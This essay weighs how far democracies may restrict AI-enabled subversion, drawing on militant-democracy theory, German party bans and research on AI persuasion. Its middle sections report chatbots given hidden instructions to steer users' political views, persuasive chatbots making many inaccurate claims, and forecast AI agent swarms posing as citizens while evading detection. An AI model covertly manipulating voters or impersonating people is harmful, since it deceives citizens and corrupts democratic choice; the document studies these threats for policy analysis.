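# How far democracies can restrict AI-enabled subversion before they lose legitimacy

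## Militant democracy and four ways a defence can defeat itself

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would use them to abolish democracy. Governments that act on it ban parties, cut their public funding, bar people from office or outlaw certain kinds of campaigning. The doctrine took shape in the 1930s, when fascists were winning seats in parliaments they intended to close. It is in dispute again, partly because the far right has revived (German politicians are arguing over whether to ban the AfD, Alternative for Germany) and partly because of AI-enabled subversion, the use of AI to corrupt or overturn democratic choice. People can now use AI to forge a candidate's voice, run crowds of invented voters or persuade citizens who do not know they are talking to a machine. In the worst case, a small group might use it to seize power.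 Some states have responded forcefully. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024 after reports of a covert online campaign, and in 2026 American and British legislators proposed powers to shut AI systems down. Every such measure restricts some of the freedom it is meant to protect, and a government that restricts that freedom too far loses its claim to be democratic.

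The modern argument goes back to Germany in 1932. Hitler campaigned that July on a promise to sweep the other parties out of the country, and his party won 37 per cent of the vote, nearly fourteen million votes and more than any other party. A ban would have overridden those voters' choice, and no government imposed one. President Hindenburg lawfully appointed Hitler chancellor the following January, and within six months Hitler had made every other party illegal. The Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels called it one of "the best jokes of democracy" that it had given its mortal enemies the means to destroy it. His remark opens Liberal Currents' *Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy*, and defenders of party bans still cite it.

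### Two meanings of legitimacy

A government has democratic legitimacy when it can rightfully claim to rule because its citizens could take part as equals in choosing it. Philosophers disagree about how much that requires. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) borrows two labels from the philosopher David Estlund. Under "fair proceduralism", a decision is legitimate because a fair procedure of majority rule produced it. "Fair deliberative proceduralism" adds that citizens should have had an equal, or at least a fair, chance to put their arguments to one another before voting. People who hold either view will object when a court strikes a party off the ballot. Those who hold the deliberative view will also object when the state silences a campaign, and have reason to object when fake accounts crowd real people out of the discussion.

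Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is the degree to which citizens accept an election, a court or a government as rightful. Researchers measure it through surveys, turnout and protest. Citizens can reject a rightful result or accept a ruler who has no rightful claim to power. Millions of Americans refused to accept the 2020 presidential result, though recounts and courts upheld it, and many rulers have been popular after rigging a vote. Majority approval of a ban therefore does not make it rightful, and a sound legal judgment may still leave a third of the country convinced that they were cheated.

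### Loewenstein's argument

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, coined the phrase "militant democracy". In the idea's founding text, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) started from the claim that fascism was a technique for getting and keeping power and had no real programme. Mussolini's followers, he thought, had marched on Rome before they wrote one. Fascist leaders attached general discontent to visible targets such as Jews or bankers, constantly repeated simple slogans, and put their followers into uniform until loyalty to the party outranked loyalty to the state.

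Loewenstein argued that the fascist technique could succeed only where democrats supplied the conditions for it. Older revolutionaries had worked in secret, and most states had laws against secret societies, but fascists wanted publicity. They needed a free press, open meetings and seats in parliament, and they took care to obtain these legally, reckoning that democrats could not deny them such rights without betraying democratic principles. Loewenstein called proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, the "gravest mistake" of democratic ideology because it let antidemocrats into parliament.

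Loewenstein did not think democrats could answer fascism with rousing propaganda of their own. Constitutional government appeals to reason, he argued, and people no longer wanted to die for liberty. He turned instead to legislation against each fascist technique, such as laws against uniforms and party militias. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, Loewenstein (1937) surveyed such measures in eleven European countries. As Malkopoulou and Kirshner (2019) recall in *Militant Democracy and Its Critics*, he went as far as recommending party bans, restrictions on speech and assembly, and a political police.

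Loewenstein himself raised the obvious objection that nobody can suppress an idea by statute. Bismarck's Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back. The tsars outlawed the communists, who ended up ruling Russia. His answer depends entirely on his opening claim that fascism was only a technique. Socialism was an idea, he said, but any technique can be resisted once people recognise it and fight it as such. He also argued that democracies had suspended rights between 1914 and 1918 with few serious objections, and that since fascists had now declared war on democracy, democrats should do whatever would save it, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

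Loewenstein's evidence was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler ended. After assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, parliament passed a law to protect the republic. Bavaria defied the law, hostile judges blunted it, and the version parliament renewed in 1930 was weaker. In the spring of 1932 an emergency decree banned political uniforms in public. The national government could not get the ban enforced because the state governments responsible for enforcing it belonged to rival political camps, and a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted it in June, less than two months after it began. Loewenstein concluded that the republic had been too timid. *Against Militant Democracy* (Kouroutakis, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same record, arguing that Weimar tried a mild form of militant democracy and it failed to stop the Nazis. Neither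 reading is secure, because most of the failures Loewenstein listed came from judges and officials who did not want to act, and the same people would have had to enforce a harsher law.

Some of his other cases are also awkward for his argument. Czechoslovakia had dissolved its German National Socialist party, but Konrad Henlein rebuilt it under a new name, and in May 1935 it won more votes than any other party in the country. France had dissolved the Croix de Feu, a paramilitary league, but its leader soon claimed two million followers for its successor. Loewenstein replied that legislation at least kept such movements within the bounds of normal parties. About eighteen months after that reply, Henlein's party was helping Hitler break up Czechoslovakia.

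The best-known form of the underlying worry is the paradox of tolerance, which the philosopher Karl Popper described in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that people who tolerate even the intolerant without limit will lose tolerance altogether, so they may suppress the intolerant. But he thought they should do so only when argument and public opinion can no longer keep the intolerant in check.

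### Kelsen's refusal

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who had helped to draft his country's constitution, gave the opposite answer in 1932, before Hitler came to power. In an essay on the defence of democracy, he wrote that democracy is the form of government that defends itself least and must feed its worst enemy at its own breast. But he argued that democrats who hold on to power against the will of the majority have already stopped being democrats. One should stay "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking", and trust that the idea of liberty will rise again. He repeated the position after 1945, having lived through persecution and exile.

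Baume and Ragazzoni trace this stubbornness to Kelsen's theory of democracy. Kelsen was a relativist about values. He thought that since nobody can prove a political conviction true, the state owes each citizen's conviction equal regard, and that majority rule is the fairest procedure because it overrides the fewest people. He expected majorities to compromise with minorities, and he wanted every view to be able to compete openly for support. But he tolerated only the peaceful expression of opinion, and he did not object to resisting a putsch.

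That last line is hard to draw. Kelsen admitted that it may be difficult to tell spreading certain ideas from preparing a coup, and he offered no method for doing so. He said that a democracy that could not endure the risk was not worth defending. Baume and Ragazzoni add that he trusted too much in the self-restraint of majorities, and that a religious or linguistic minority may have no realistic prospect of ever becoming a majority.

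Kelsen's most famous argument, that a democracy may not defy its majority, also does not fit the case that prompted it. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Even in March 1933, with Hitler already chancellor and his stormtroopers in the streets, they took 44 per cent. The argument would therefore have allowed the republic to act against them. Kelsen's relativism, the demand for equal regard to every opinion, is what forbids banning a party with 37 per cent of the vote, or with 5, and hardly anyone who has written on the subject since the war accepts it.

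### The modern dispute

The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman do side with Kelsen, but they reach his conclusion without his relativism. They argued in 2017 that before a state can exclude the enemies of democracy, someone has to decide who those enemies are. That decision determines who belongs to the political community, and the community cannot make it democratically, because a vote needs an electorate and the decision is supposed to define that electorate. They conclude that the decision contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness".

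Baume and Ragazzoni reply that voters can draw the boundary of acceptable politics for themselves, as Swiss voters did in February 2020 when they approved extending the country's anti-racism law to cover discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. The example proves less than they want, because the Swiss restricted what people may do and say without removing anyone from the electorate. Citizens who opposed the extension could vote against it.

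A better reply is that a hard judgment need not be arbitrary. Courts routinely decide what counts as negligence or fraud. A decision becomes arbitrary when officials make it without a published rule or evidence, or when the judge stands to gain from the result. A law that names conduct, such as running a militia or keeping opponents away from polling stations, leaves officials far less discretion than a law that asks them to assess a party's aims. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection is therefore a serious one against bans based on ideology, but much weaker against penalties for acts.

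Alexander Kirshner, a political theorist at Duke University, builds on that distinction. In his account, everyone has a right to take part in politics, including antidemocrats. The state may step in once some people interfere with the participation of others, but only to repair that damage, never to produce better politics. Even a justified restriction partly wrongs someone, so the state should impose it with regret and keep it small. His model, in his chapter of the volume he edited with Anthoula Malkopoulou, is the American Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required places with a record of keeping Black citizens from voting to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Segregationists kept their votes and parties and lost only the power to disenfranchise their neighbours. Kirshner also insists that inaction has victims, since a government that does nothing may be leaving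 a minority without the vote.

The weakness of Kirshner's rule is timing. A party that campaigns peacefully to abolish elections interferes with nobody until it has won, and by then its members run the police. Loewenstein had complained that repressive counteraction "usually comes too late". The rule suits abuses that happen in the open and can be undone, such as a discriminatory voting law, but it is poorly suited to a single decisive seizure of power.

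Bastiaan Rijpkema, a legal philosopher at Leiden University, addresses that problem in *Militant Democracy* (2018). He treats democracy as a system for correcting its own mistakes, in which citizens can revoke their earlier decisions. A majority may choose foolishly because it can choose again, but it may not abolish the means of choosing again. A ban is justified when a party threatens those means. Kelsen's own premise, that nobody can be sure of being right, is then a reason to keep every decision revocable, including a decision in favour of dictatorship.

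Nitzschner, in *Democratising militant democracy?*, finds a bias towards existing institutions in theories of this kind. Once lawyers equate the essential core of democracy with particular arrangements, anyone who wants to replace those arrangements becomes a target, and Rijpkema accepts that the state might repress opposition to voting itself. Yet some reformers would like to fill parliament by lot, which treats citizens as equals and lets them change course later. Rijpkema's own principle gives no reason to ban those reformers, provided that judges ask whether people could still reverse the change, and not just whether it departs from the present constitution. The principle also counts against permanent bans by the state, because nobody can correct them.

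Kouroutakis, a law professor at IE University in Spain, would rather do without bans altogether. He divides militant democracy into a hard version, which dissolves parties, and a soft one, which cuts their funding or prosecutes their members. Dissolved parties, he argues, come back under new names and gain a story of victimhood. Soft measures are slow and invite laws written for a single opponent. In 2013 the Greek parliament suspended public funding for parties whose leaders were in jail awaiting trial, a rule that fitted the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn and nobody else. Golden Dawn took 7 per cent of the vote in 2012 and was the country's third-largest party by 2015. (The ordinary criminal law did better in the end. The party dropped out of parliament in 2019, and in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation.)

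His alternative, which he calls strategic democracy, is to choose voting systems that disadvantage parties with more opponents than supporters. France came close to testing this in the 1980s. In 1986 it elected its parliament by proportional representation, and the far-right National Front won 35 seats with 9.65 per cent of the vote. In 1988 it returned to two rounds of voting, which let everyone else unite against the Front's candidates in the second round. The Front won 9.66 per cent of the vote but only one seat.

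The method's main attraction is that no official had to declare anyone an enemy. But more than two million voters got one deputy between them, which is also a form of exclusion. French politicians also had their own interests in mind. President Mitterrand brought in proportional representation because he feared a victory for the mainstream right more than a few National Front deputies, and Kouroutakis himself thinks that Jacques Chirac's government probably restored the old system for partisan advantage. The method also stops working when an extreme party grows large enough. In Britain in 2024, Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote, and a party hostile to democracy could do the same against a divided opposition.

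In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018), Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object to militant democracy as elitist, arguing that it grows out of distrust of ordinary people's ability to govern themselves. They agree with Kelsen that excluding antidemocrats is as undemocratic as excluding anyone else, but disagree with him over inequality, which leaves many citizens with formal rights they cannot use. Their social model would defend democracy by redistribution and social security, so that fewer people have cause to turn against it. The idea also has roots in Weimar, where the jurist Hermann Heller hoped that an economy serving the many would make its citizens loyal, as Malkopoulou describes in *Hermann Heller on Democratic Self-Defence*.

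Critics say the social model is itself elitist, because it seems to treat some voters' opinions as symptoms of hardship when those voters may have reasoned their way to them. Philosophy News' *Democratic Self-Defense* replies that everyone, rich or poor, can be swayed in irrational ways, and that officials have a duty to look after the conditions on which free institutions depend. That seems right, at least for policies that a government could also justify on grounds of fairness. The social model's main weakness is that redistribution takes years, so it cannot help an election official who learns of a forged recording two days before the vote.

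### Exclusion, error, backlash and misuse

These disagreements yield four distinct ways in which a defence can damage the democracy it is meant to protect.

Exclusion is the injury Kelsen feared, in which the defence removes the equal participation that makes an outcome democratic. In May 2023 the Greek supreme court upheld a ban that kept the Hellenes, a far-right party founded by a jailed former Golden Dawn politician, out of that month's election. The judges may well have been right about the party, but its supporters could not vote for it, and any later claim that parliament represented the Greeks had to be qualified for that reason. Exclusion does harm even when the defenders have made no mistake, and the harm grows with the number of voters who lose their choice.

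Error means that the defence targets lawful politics, or a threat that is absent or too small to matter. The American Communist Party had never elected a member of Congress when prosecutors charged its leaders under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate the overthrow of the government. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951, in *Dennis v. United States*. Kouroutakis, following the legal historian Geoffrey Stone, thinks the state should have punished the defendants for anything they had done, not for a doctrine they preached.

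A defence can also cause backlash, strengthening its target or lowering trust in the institutions that used it. Bismarck's law against the socialists is a better example than Loewenstein allowed. While the law was in force, the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from under 8 per cent in 1878 to almost 20 per cent in 1890. Rapid industrial growth explains some of the rise, so the law may not have caused it, but it did not prevent it. The political scientist Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser, writing in Malkopoulou and Kirshner's edited volume, expects a similar backlash when states use such laws on populists, whose case is that a corrupt elite is out to silence the people.

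Misuse happens when current or future rulers use the tool against their rivals. Unlike error, it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman warn that rulers with such a power can exclude more and more competitors, and so do the antidemocrats' work for them. In Finland, one of the countries in Loewenstein's survey, the semi-fascist Lapua movement bullied politicians in 1930 into reforms that barred Communists from parliament and local councils, over the opposition of the Social Democrats. The case does not wholly support critics of militant democracy, because the government used the same legislation to ban the Lapua movement when it attempted a revolt in 1932.

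### Proportionality

Courts in Europe and many other places judge whether restrictions on rights are proportionate. A restriction must have a legitimate aim, help achieve that aim, be no harsher than needed, and do less harm than good.

The German uniform ban of 1932 shows how the test works. Stopping uniformed men from intimidating the public is a legitimate aim. The ban restricted the men only slightly, since they kept their votes, their party and their right to speak. A milder rule, perhaps one confined to marches or areas near polling stations, might have been enough, though a court could reasonably doubt it. The ban failed on suitability because several state governments would not enforce it, so it could not achieve its aim.

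A party ban serves a similar aim but is far more drastic, so the main question is whether milder measures would be enough. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted guidelines in 1999 that tell governments to assess how serious the threat is and to consider first whether fines, other administrative measures or the prosecution of individual members would deal with it. The guidelines say a court should decide, after a fair and open trial. The Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller applies the same reasoning to individuals. He would let a state restrict a person's political rights only in exceptional cases, when that person has the resources to subvert democracy and is about to do so, and only for a limited time.

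Judges who apply the test conscientiously will catch many errors, because they have to see evidence of a threat. They will weigh exclusion among a measure's harms. They should consider backlash under suitability, since a ban that strengthens its target does not advance its aim, but they can only guess in advance whether it will happen. Judges also tend to defer to governments when the danger looks grave, as the US Supreme Court did in 1951 and as Kouroutakis thinks the European Court of Human Rights does over party bans.

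Courts mostly cannot prevent misuse. A court rules on the measure before it, taken by the present government for the reasons that government gives, and cannot rule on what a different government will do with the same power in ten years. Legislators have to guard against that when they write the power, by specifying who may invoke it, who can overrule them, and when it ends. The usual device is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Bismarck's law had one. The Reichstag extended the law four times but refused to do so again in January 1890, and it lapsed that September.

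## What AI adds to political subversion, and how much has been measured

When judges apply the proportionality test to a restriction on AI-enabled subversion, they weigh it against the harm it would prevent, so they need some idea of how large that harm is. Researchers have run very large experiments on chatbots that argue with voters, and several smaller ones on forged videos. They have far less evidence on how large numbers of AI accounts posing as citizens would affect an election.

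Ordinary campaigns already persuade voters, target them and exaggerate, so researchers have to identify what AI changes. A chatbot can argue with every voter individually, which no party has enough canvassers to do. Software can write a different message for each recipient at almost no cost. Anyone can make a deepfake, which is synthetic audio, images or video of a real person appearing to say or do something they did not. One operator can run thousands of accounts that pass for independent citizens. A party could use chatbots and tailored messages openly, since they are cheaper versions of what campaigns have always done. Deepfakes and fake citizens mostly work by deceiving people about who is speaking.

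### Chatbots that argue with voters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. On average, participants ended 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than a control group. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

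The paper, published in *Science*, is mainly about what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Model size mattered less than many people had feared, since ten times the computing power in training went with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o many times its size. A government that regulated only the leading AI companies would therefore miss some persuasive models.

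Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect seems to come from facts, or at least from claims that sound factual. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Chatbots in those settings made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims did not appear to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. A content rule, meaning a restriction that depends on what a message says, could therefore stop chatbots from making false claims without making them much less persuasive.

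Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before real elections in a 2025 *Nature* study, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the results in the same journal. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, whereas political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' advantage, because a point on a rating scale is not a point of the vote. In a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. The team also ran tests before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Scientific American reported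 larger shifts there than in the United States. According to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Telling voters this is worth doing for their sake, but it evidently does not cancel the effect.

Chatbots also out-persuade elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched chatbots against 56 such debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, yet the chatbots shifted people's views 4.6 points more. The chatbots' advantage came from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it only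 tied with the debaters, who by then had trained against the AI that beat them. In a separate test, chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, so the effect extends beyond ratings on a scale.

### What happens in ordinary use

All of these researchers paid people to have a political conversation, but outside an experiment voters have to want one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference that makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state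 payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small amount, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument produced a shift of roughly 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of roughly 21.

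The hidden chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid them to have ten conversations a week and added prompts to steer them towards economic topics. The argument also had little effect on those who did encounter it. Users whose habits offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views shifted no more. Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

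This is strong evidence about one threat, a company that secretly changes its assistant's instructions to steer the public. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains its model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not attempt, or about an operator who contacts voters first. They also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to shift, so a hidden campaign about a well-known candidate would probably achieve even less. Some voters ask chatbots about politics on their own, but not often. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

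Persuasion also fades. In both the British and the American experiments, between a third and two fifths of the effect remained after a month, so a conversation in the final week of a campaign would matter much more than one months earlier. Whether rival chatbots would cancel each other out is untested, because each participant heard from only one advocate on a given question. Equally good chatbots on both sides should largely offset each other, as rival advertisements do, though voters would hear more false claims from both. They would not offset each other if one side had much better AI, or if it campaigned in secret and its opponents did not know to respond.

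Velez and colleagues point out that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election. The same is true of posters and leaflets, which nobody calls subversion, so the size of an effect cannot justify a restriction by itself. Concealment is a better ground, because people who think they are getting neutral help cannot discount a party's message as they could if they knew its source.

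### Tailored messages

Political scientists used to doubt that microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals, was worth the effort. Campaigners had to profile each person and then write something to suit them, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Language models remove most of that work. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, imagines a European referendum on mass deportation in 2029, in which a retiree receives a video about pensions and a young environmentalist receives one about overpopulation. Altman expects such messages to be "vastly more effective than any broadcast message".

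AI has made targeting much cheaper, but experiments so far have not shown that it makes targeting much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of personalising the argument and found an average gain of 0.43 points, and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

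Lowering the cost of political organising is not obviously a threat either. Altman worries that AI will let one person draft a legally sound referendum proposal and organise the collection of signatures, but a tenants' group without a lawyer could use it to do the same. Restricting this would be an error in the sense used earlier, a defence aimed at lawful politics. His better objection is that voters who each receive a private message no longer share a debate. Opponents cannot rebut a claim they never see, and experiments on persuasion do not measure the loss of shared debate. A structural rule, which governs how messages are made, paid for, targeted or spread regardless of content, could address this by requiring campaigns to publish every version they send.

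### Deepfakes

Unlike an ordinary attack advert, a deepfake makes its targets appear to discredit themselves, but several experiments suggest that it does about as much damage as older kinds of lie. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that researchers who tested 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 found little evidence that deepfakes were unusually good at fooling voters or changing their view of politicians. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish study in which an undergraduate's homemade deepfakes made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians in them, but not consistently more so than the same claims in text.

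Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), a study of 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged politicians' reputations, but text-only fakes did not. Fact checks by journalists reduced the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment on American and Dutch viewers in which the damage occurred even when people realised that the video was fake, which counts against relying on labels alone. The damage had mostly faded within a week. Anyone can now make far better fakes than researchers could in 2020, so the reassuring finding from that year deserves less weight than the later ones.

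The harm would be greatest just before a vote, when there is no time for it to fade or for journalists to check a recording. In Slovakia, a fabricated recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging circulated days before the 2023 election, and the candidate's party finished about five points behind the winner. Altman suggests that the recording may have swayed a very close contest, but five points is a wide gap to attribute to one recording.

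### Swarms of invented citizens

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the fullest account of AI swarms, and it is explicitly a forecast. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar things at similar times, which is how platforms caught them. Agents that write in local slang and post on irregular schedules would be much harder to spot.

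Schroeder and colleagues begin with Russia's 2016 operation using fake Twitter accounts, in which one per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the limits of human staff, who are expensive, slow and unable to test many messages at once. AI removes those limits. A swarm of AI-run accounts could join many separate communities and make a fringe opinion look like the common view in each. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it. A swarm could also harass a journalist until she gave up public life, or fill the web with text that developers later use to train new models. Schroeder and colleagues call these "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms are run.

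The forecast is plausible, but the Russian case supports only part of it. Human labour was one obstacle in 2016, and reaching people who were undecided and paying attention was another. AI does not obviously solve the second problem, as Velez and colleagues found with their hidden chatbot. But a swarm can join political arguments already in progress, whereas an assistant has to wait for someone to raise the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but the effect of these operations on votes is unknown.

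Schroeder and colleagues argue that friendly AI swarms might not offset hostile ones, because platforms tend to reward outrage and honest campaigners cannot use impersonation or deceit. They would instead have platforms look for suspicious coordination, so that no official has to rule on whether each post is true. They admit that a detector could mistake a sudden burst of real grassroots activity for a swarm, and that governments could turn badly designed mandates into political weapons. A swarm could also succeed through its victims' response, they write, by spreading doubt about courts and electoral commissions so that "emergency" measures such as postponing an election seem reasonable.

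### Harm from the response

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which general warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, but led them to think real ones were fake. A politician caught on camera would benefit from that doubt. But a researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to identify political deepfakes, so teaching people what to look for is probably safer than giving them a general warning.

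Labels also have side effects. New York University researchers found that voters reacted negatively to AI disclaimers on political adverts, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. A candidate who had used AI to tidy up a photograph would presumably face some of that reaction too.

Many Americans would support restrictions that go much further than labels. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, between 69 and 76 per cent of responses expressed worry about deceptive uses such as deepfakes and fake grassroots support, but 63 per cent also expressed worry about campaigns using AI to write text, and 54 per cent about transcription. In the second, 38 per cent of participants who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections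 supported stopping and forbidding powerful AI systems "for the time being", against 29 per cent in a control group. That question concerned all powerful AI, so it does not measure support for banning political AI alone. The result does suggest that reading about election deception makes some people more willing to accept a ban far wider than the problem.

The same participants did not rate elections as less fair after reading about the deception. This is some evidence against Altman's prediction that AI will corrode trust in results, although reading a short text is a weak substitute for living through such a campaign. In the third study, parties did not lose favour, even among independents, when Jungherr and colleagues attributed deceptive AI use to them. This strengthens the case for some legal limit, because on this evidence voters do not punish deceptive parties themselves, which would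 be the mildest remedy.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Supporters of stricter measures can reply that waiting for proof is dangerous. If a covert campaign put an authoritarian party in office, the party might change the rules so that nobody could reverse the result. Research also lags behind the technology, and the chatbots in the 2025 experiments are already well behind the best ones of 2026. Supporters can therefore argue that a government should act on a credible forecast when the harm would be grave and irreversible and proof may come too late.

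The US Supreme Court reasoned in much this way in *Dennis*, the case of the American Communist leaders. It asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. If the evil is the end of democracy, that test will approve almost any restriction, even when the danger is very improbable. But the restriction also carries a grave and improbable risk, which is misuse by a later government, and a precautionary argument is incomplete unless it counts both dangers.

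Precaution therefore works best as an argument for measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo. One example is requiring platforms to search for coordinated accounts and give independent researchers access to the data, provided that people wrongly taken for bots can appeal. This takes away nobody's vote and would produce the missing evidence. Present knowledge about swarms supports little more than that. The case for acting against the gravest danger, the use of AI to seize power, rests entirely on precaution.

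Experiments have measured harm from chatbots and deepfakes, but the results support only narrow rules. They justify outside audits of popular assistants, because any hidden instruction must affect what the chatbot tells people. They also justify quick action against forged recordings in the last days of a campaign. The evidence on tailored messages supports publicity but not a ban. A court cannot use these experiments to determine how many votes a covert campaign moved, and Romania's judges had no such figure when they annulled the 2024 presidential election.

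## The German party bans and the dispute over the AfD

A party ban takes a choice away from everyone who would have voted for that party, and German judges have been deciding since the 1950s when that is acceptable. The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, allows bans because its drafters shared Loewenstein's view that the Weimar Republic had been too tolerant of its enemies. The Federal Constitutional Court banned one party in 1952 and another in 1956, and two later attempts to ban a third party failed. The current dispute is over the AfD, which won more than ten million votes in the federal election of February 2025. On 8 December 2026 the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, a state in the former East Germany, elected an AfD politician as premier.

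### Article 21

Article 21 of the Basic Law gives parties a role in forming the people's political will but limits that role. In the English text published by the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), a party is unconstitutional if it seeks to damage or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or if it endangers the country's survival. Judges may infer this from the party's aims or its supporters' behaviour.

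The protected order covers much less than the whole constitution. In 2017 the court reduced it to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It observed that monarchies and centralised states can also be democratic, so a German party may campaign for either. This partly answers Nitzschner's complaint that lawyers confuse existing institutions with democracy itself.

The Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government can each apply for a ban, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). A state government can also apply, but only against a party that operates solely in that state. The court first decides from the written submissions whether the application is well enough supported, and holds a full hearing only if it is. A ruling against the party needs a two-thirds majority of the eight-member panel, or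 six votes, so three judges can block it.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the constitution gives it, rather than the executive, the power to ban parties so that an independent court decides by constitutional standards alone. A German interior minister can ban an ordinary association by order, and ministers have banned many neo-Nazi and Islamist groups that way, but no minister can ban a party.

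If the court bans a party, it dissolves the organisation, forbids anyone to found a substitute and may confiscate the party's property. The party's members lose their seats in the federal and state parliaments, and anyone who keeps the organisation running commits a crime. Rijpkema's theory defends democracy as a way of correcting mistakes, and by that theory the ban's worst feature is that it has no end date.

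### The bans of the 1950s

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in October 1949. Its best-known speaker was Otto Ernst Remer, an officer who had helped to crush the July 1944 plot against Hitler. The party won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951. The federal government applied for a ban that November, and the court granted it in October 1952. The judges relied on the party's top-down organisation, its programme's resemblance to the Nazi party's, and the Nazi past of most of its leaders.

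Critics find this ban the hardest to fault. The party had real support, its leaders' record was public, and the state acted before the party held power anywhere. Sixteen deputies in Lower Saxony and eight in Bremen lost their seats, so the court undid part of two elections. But no strong successor appeared in the following decade. The ban probably deserves only some of the credit, because the economy was booming and Konrad Adenauer's governing coalition was absorbing voters from the right.

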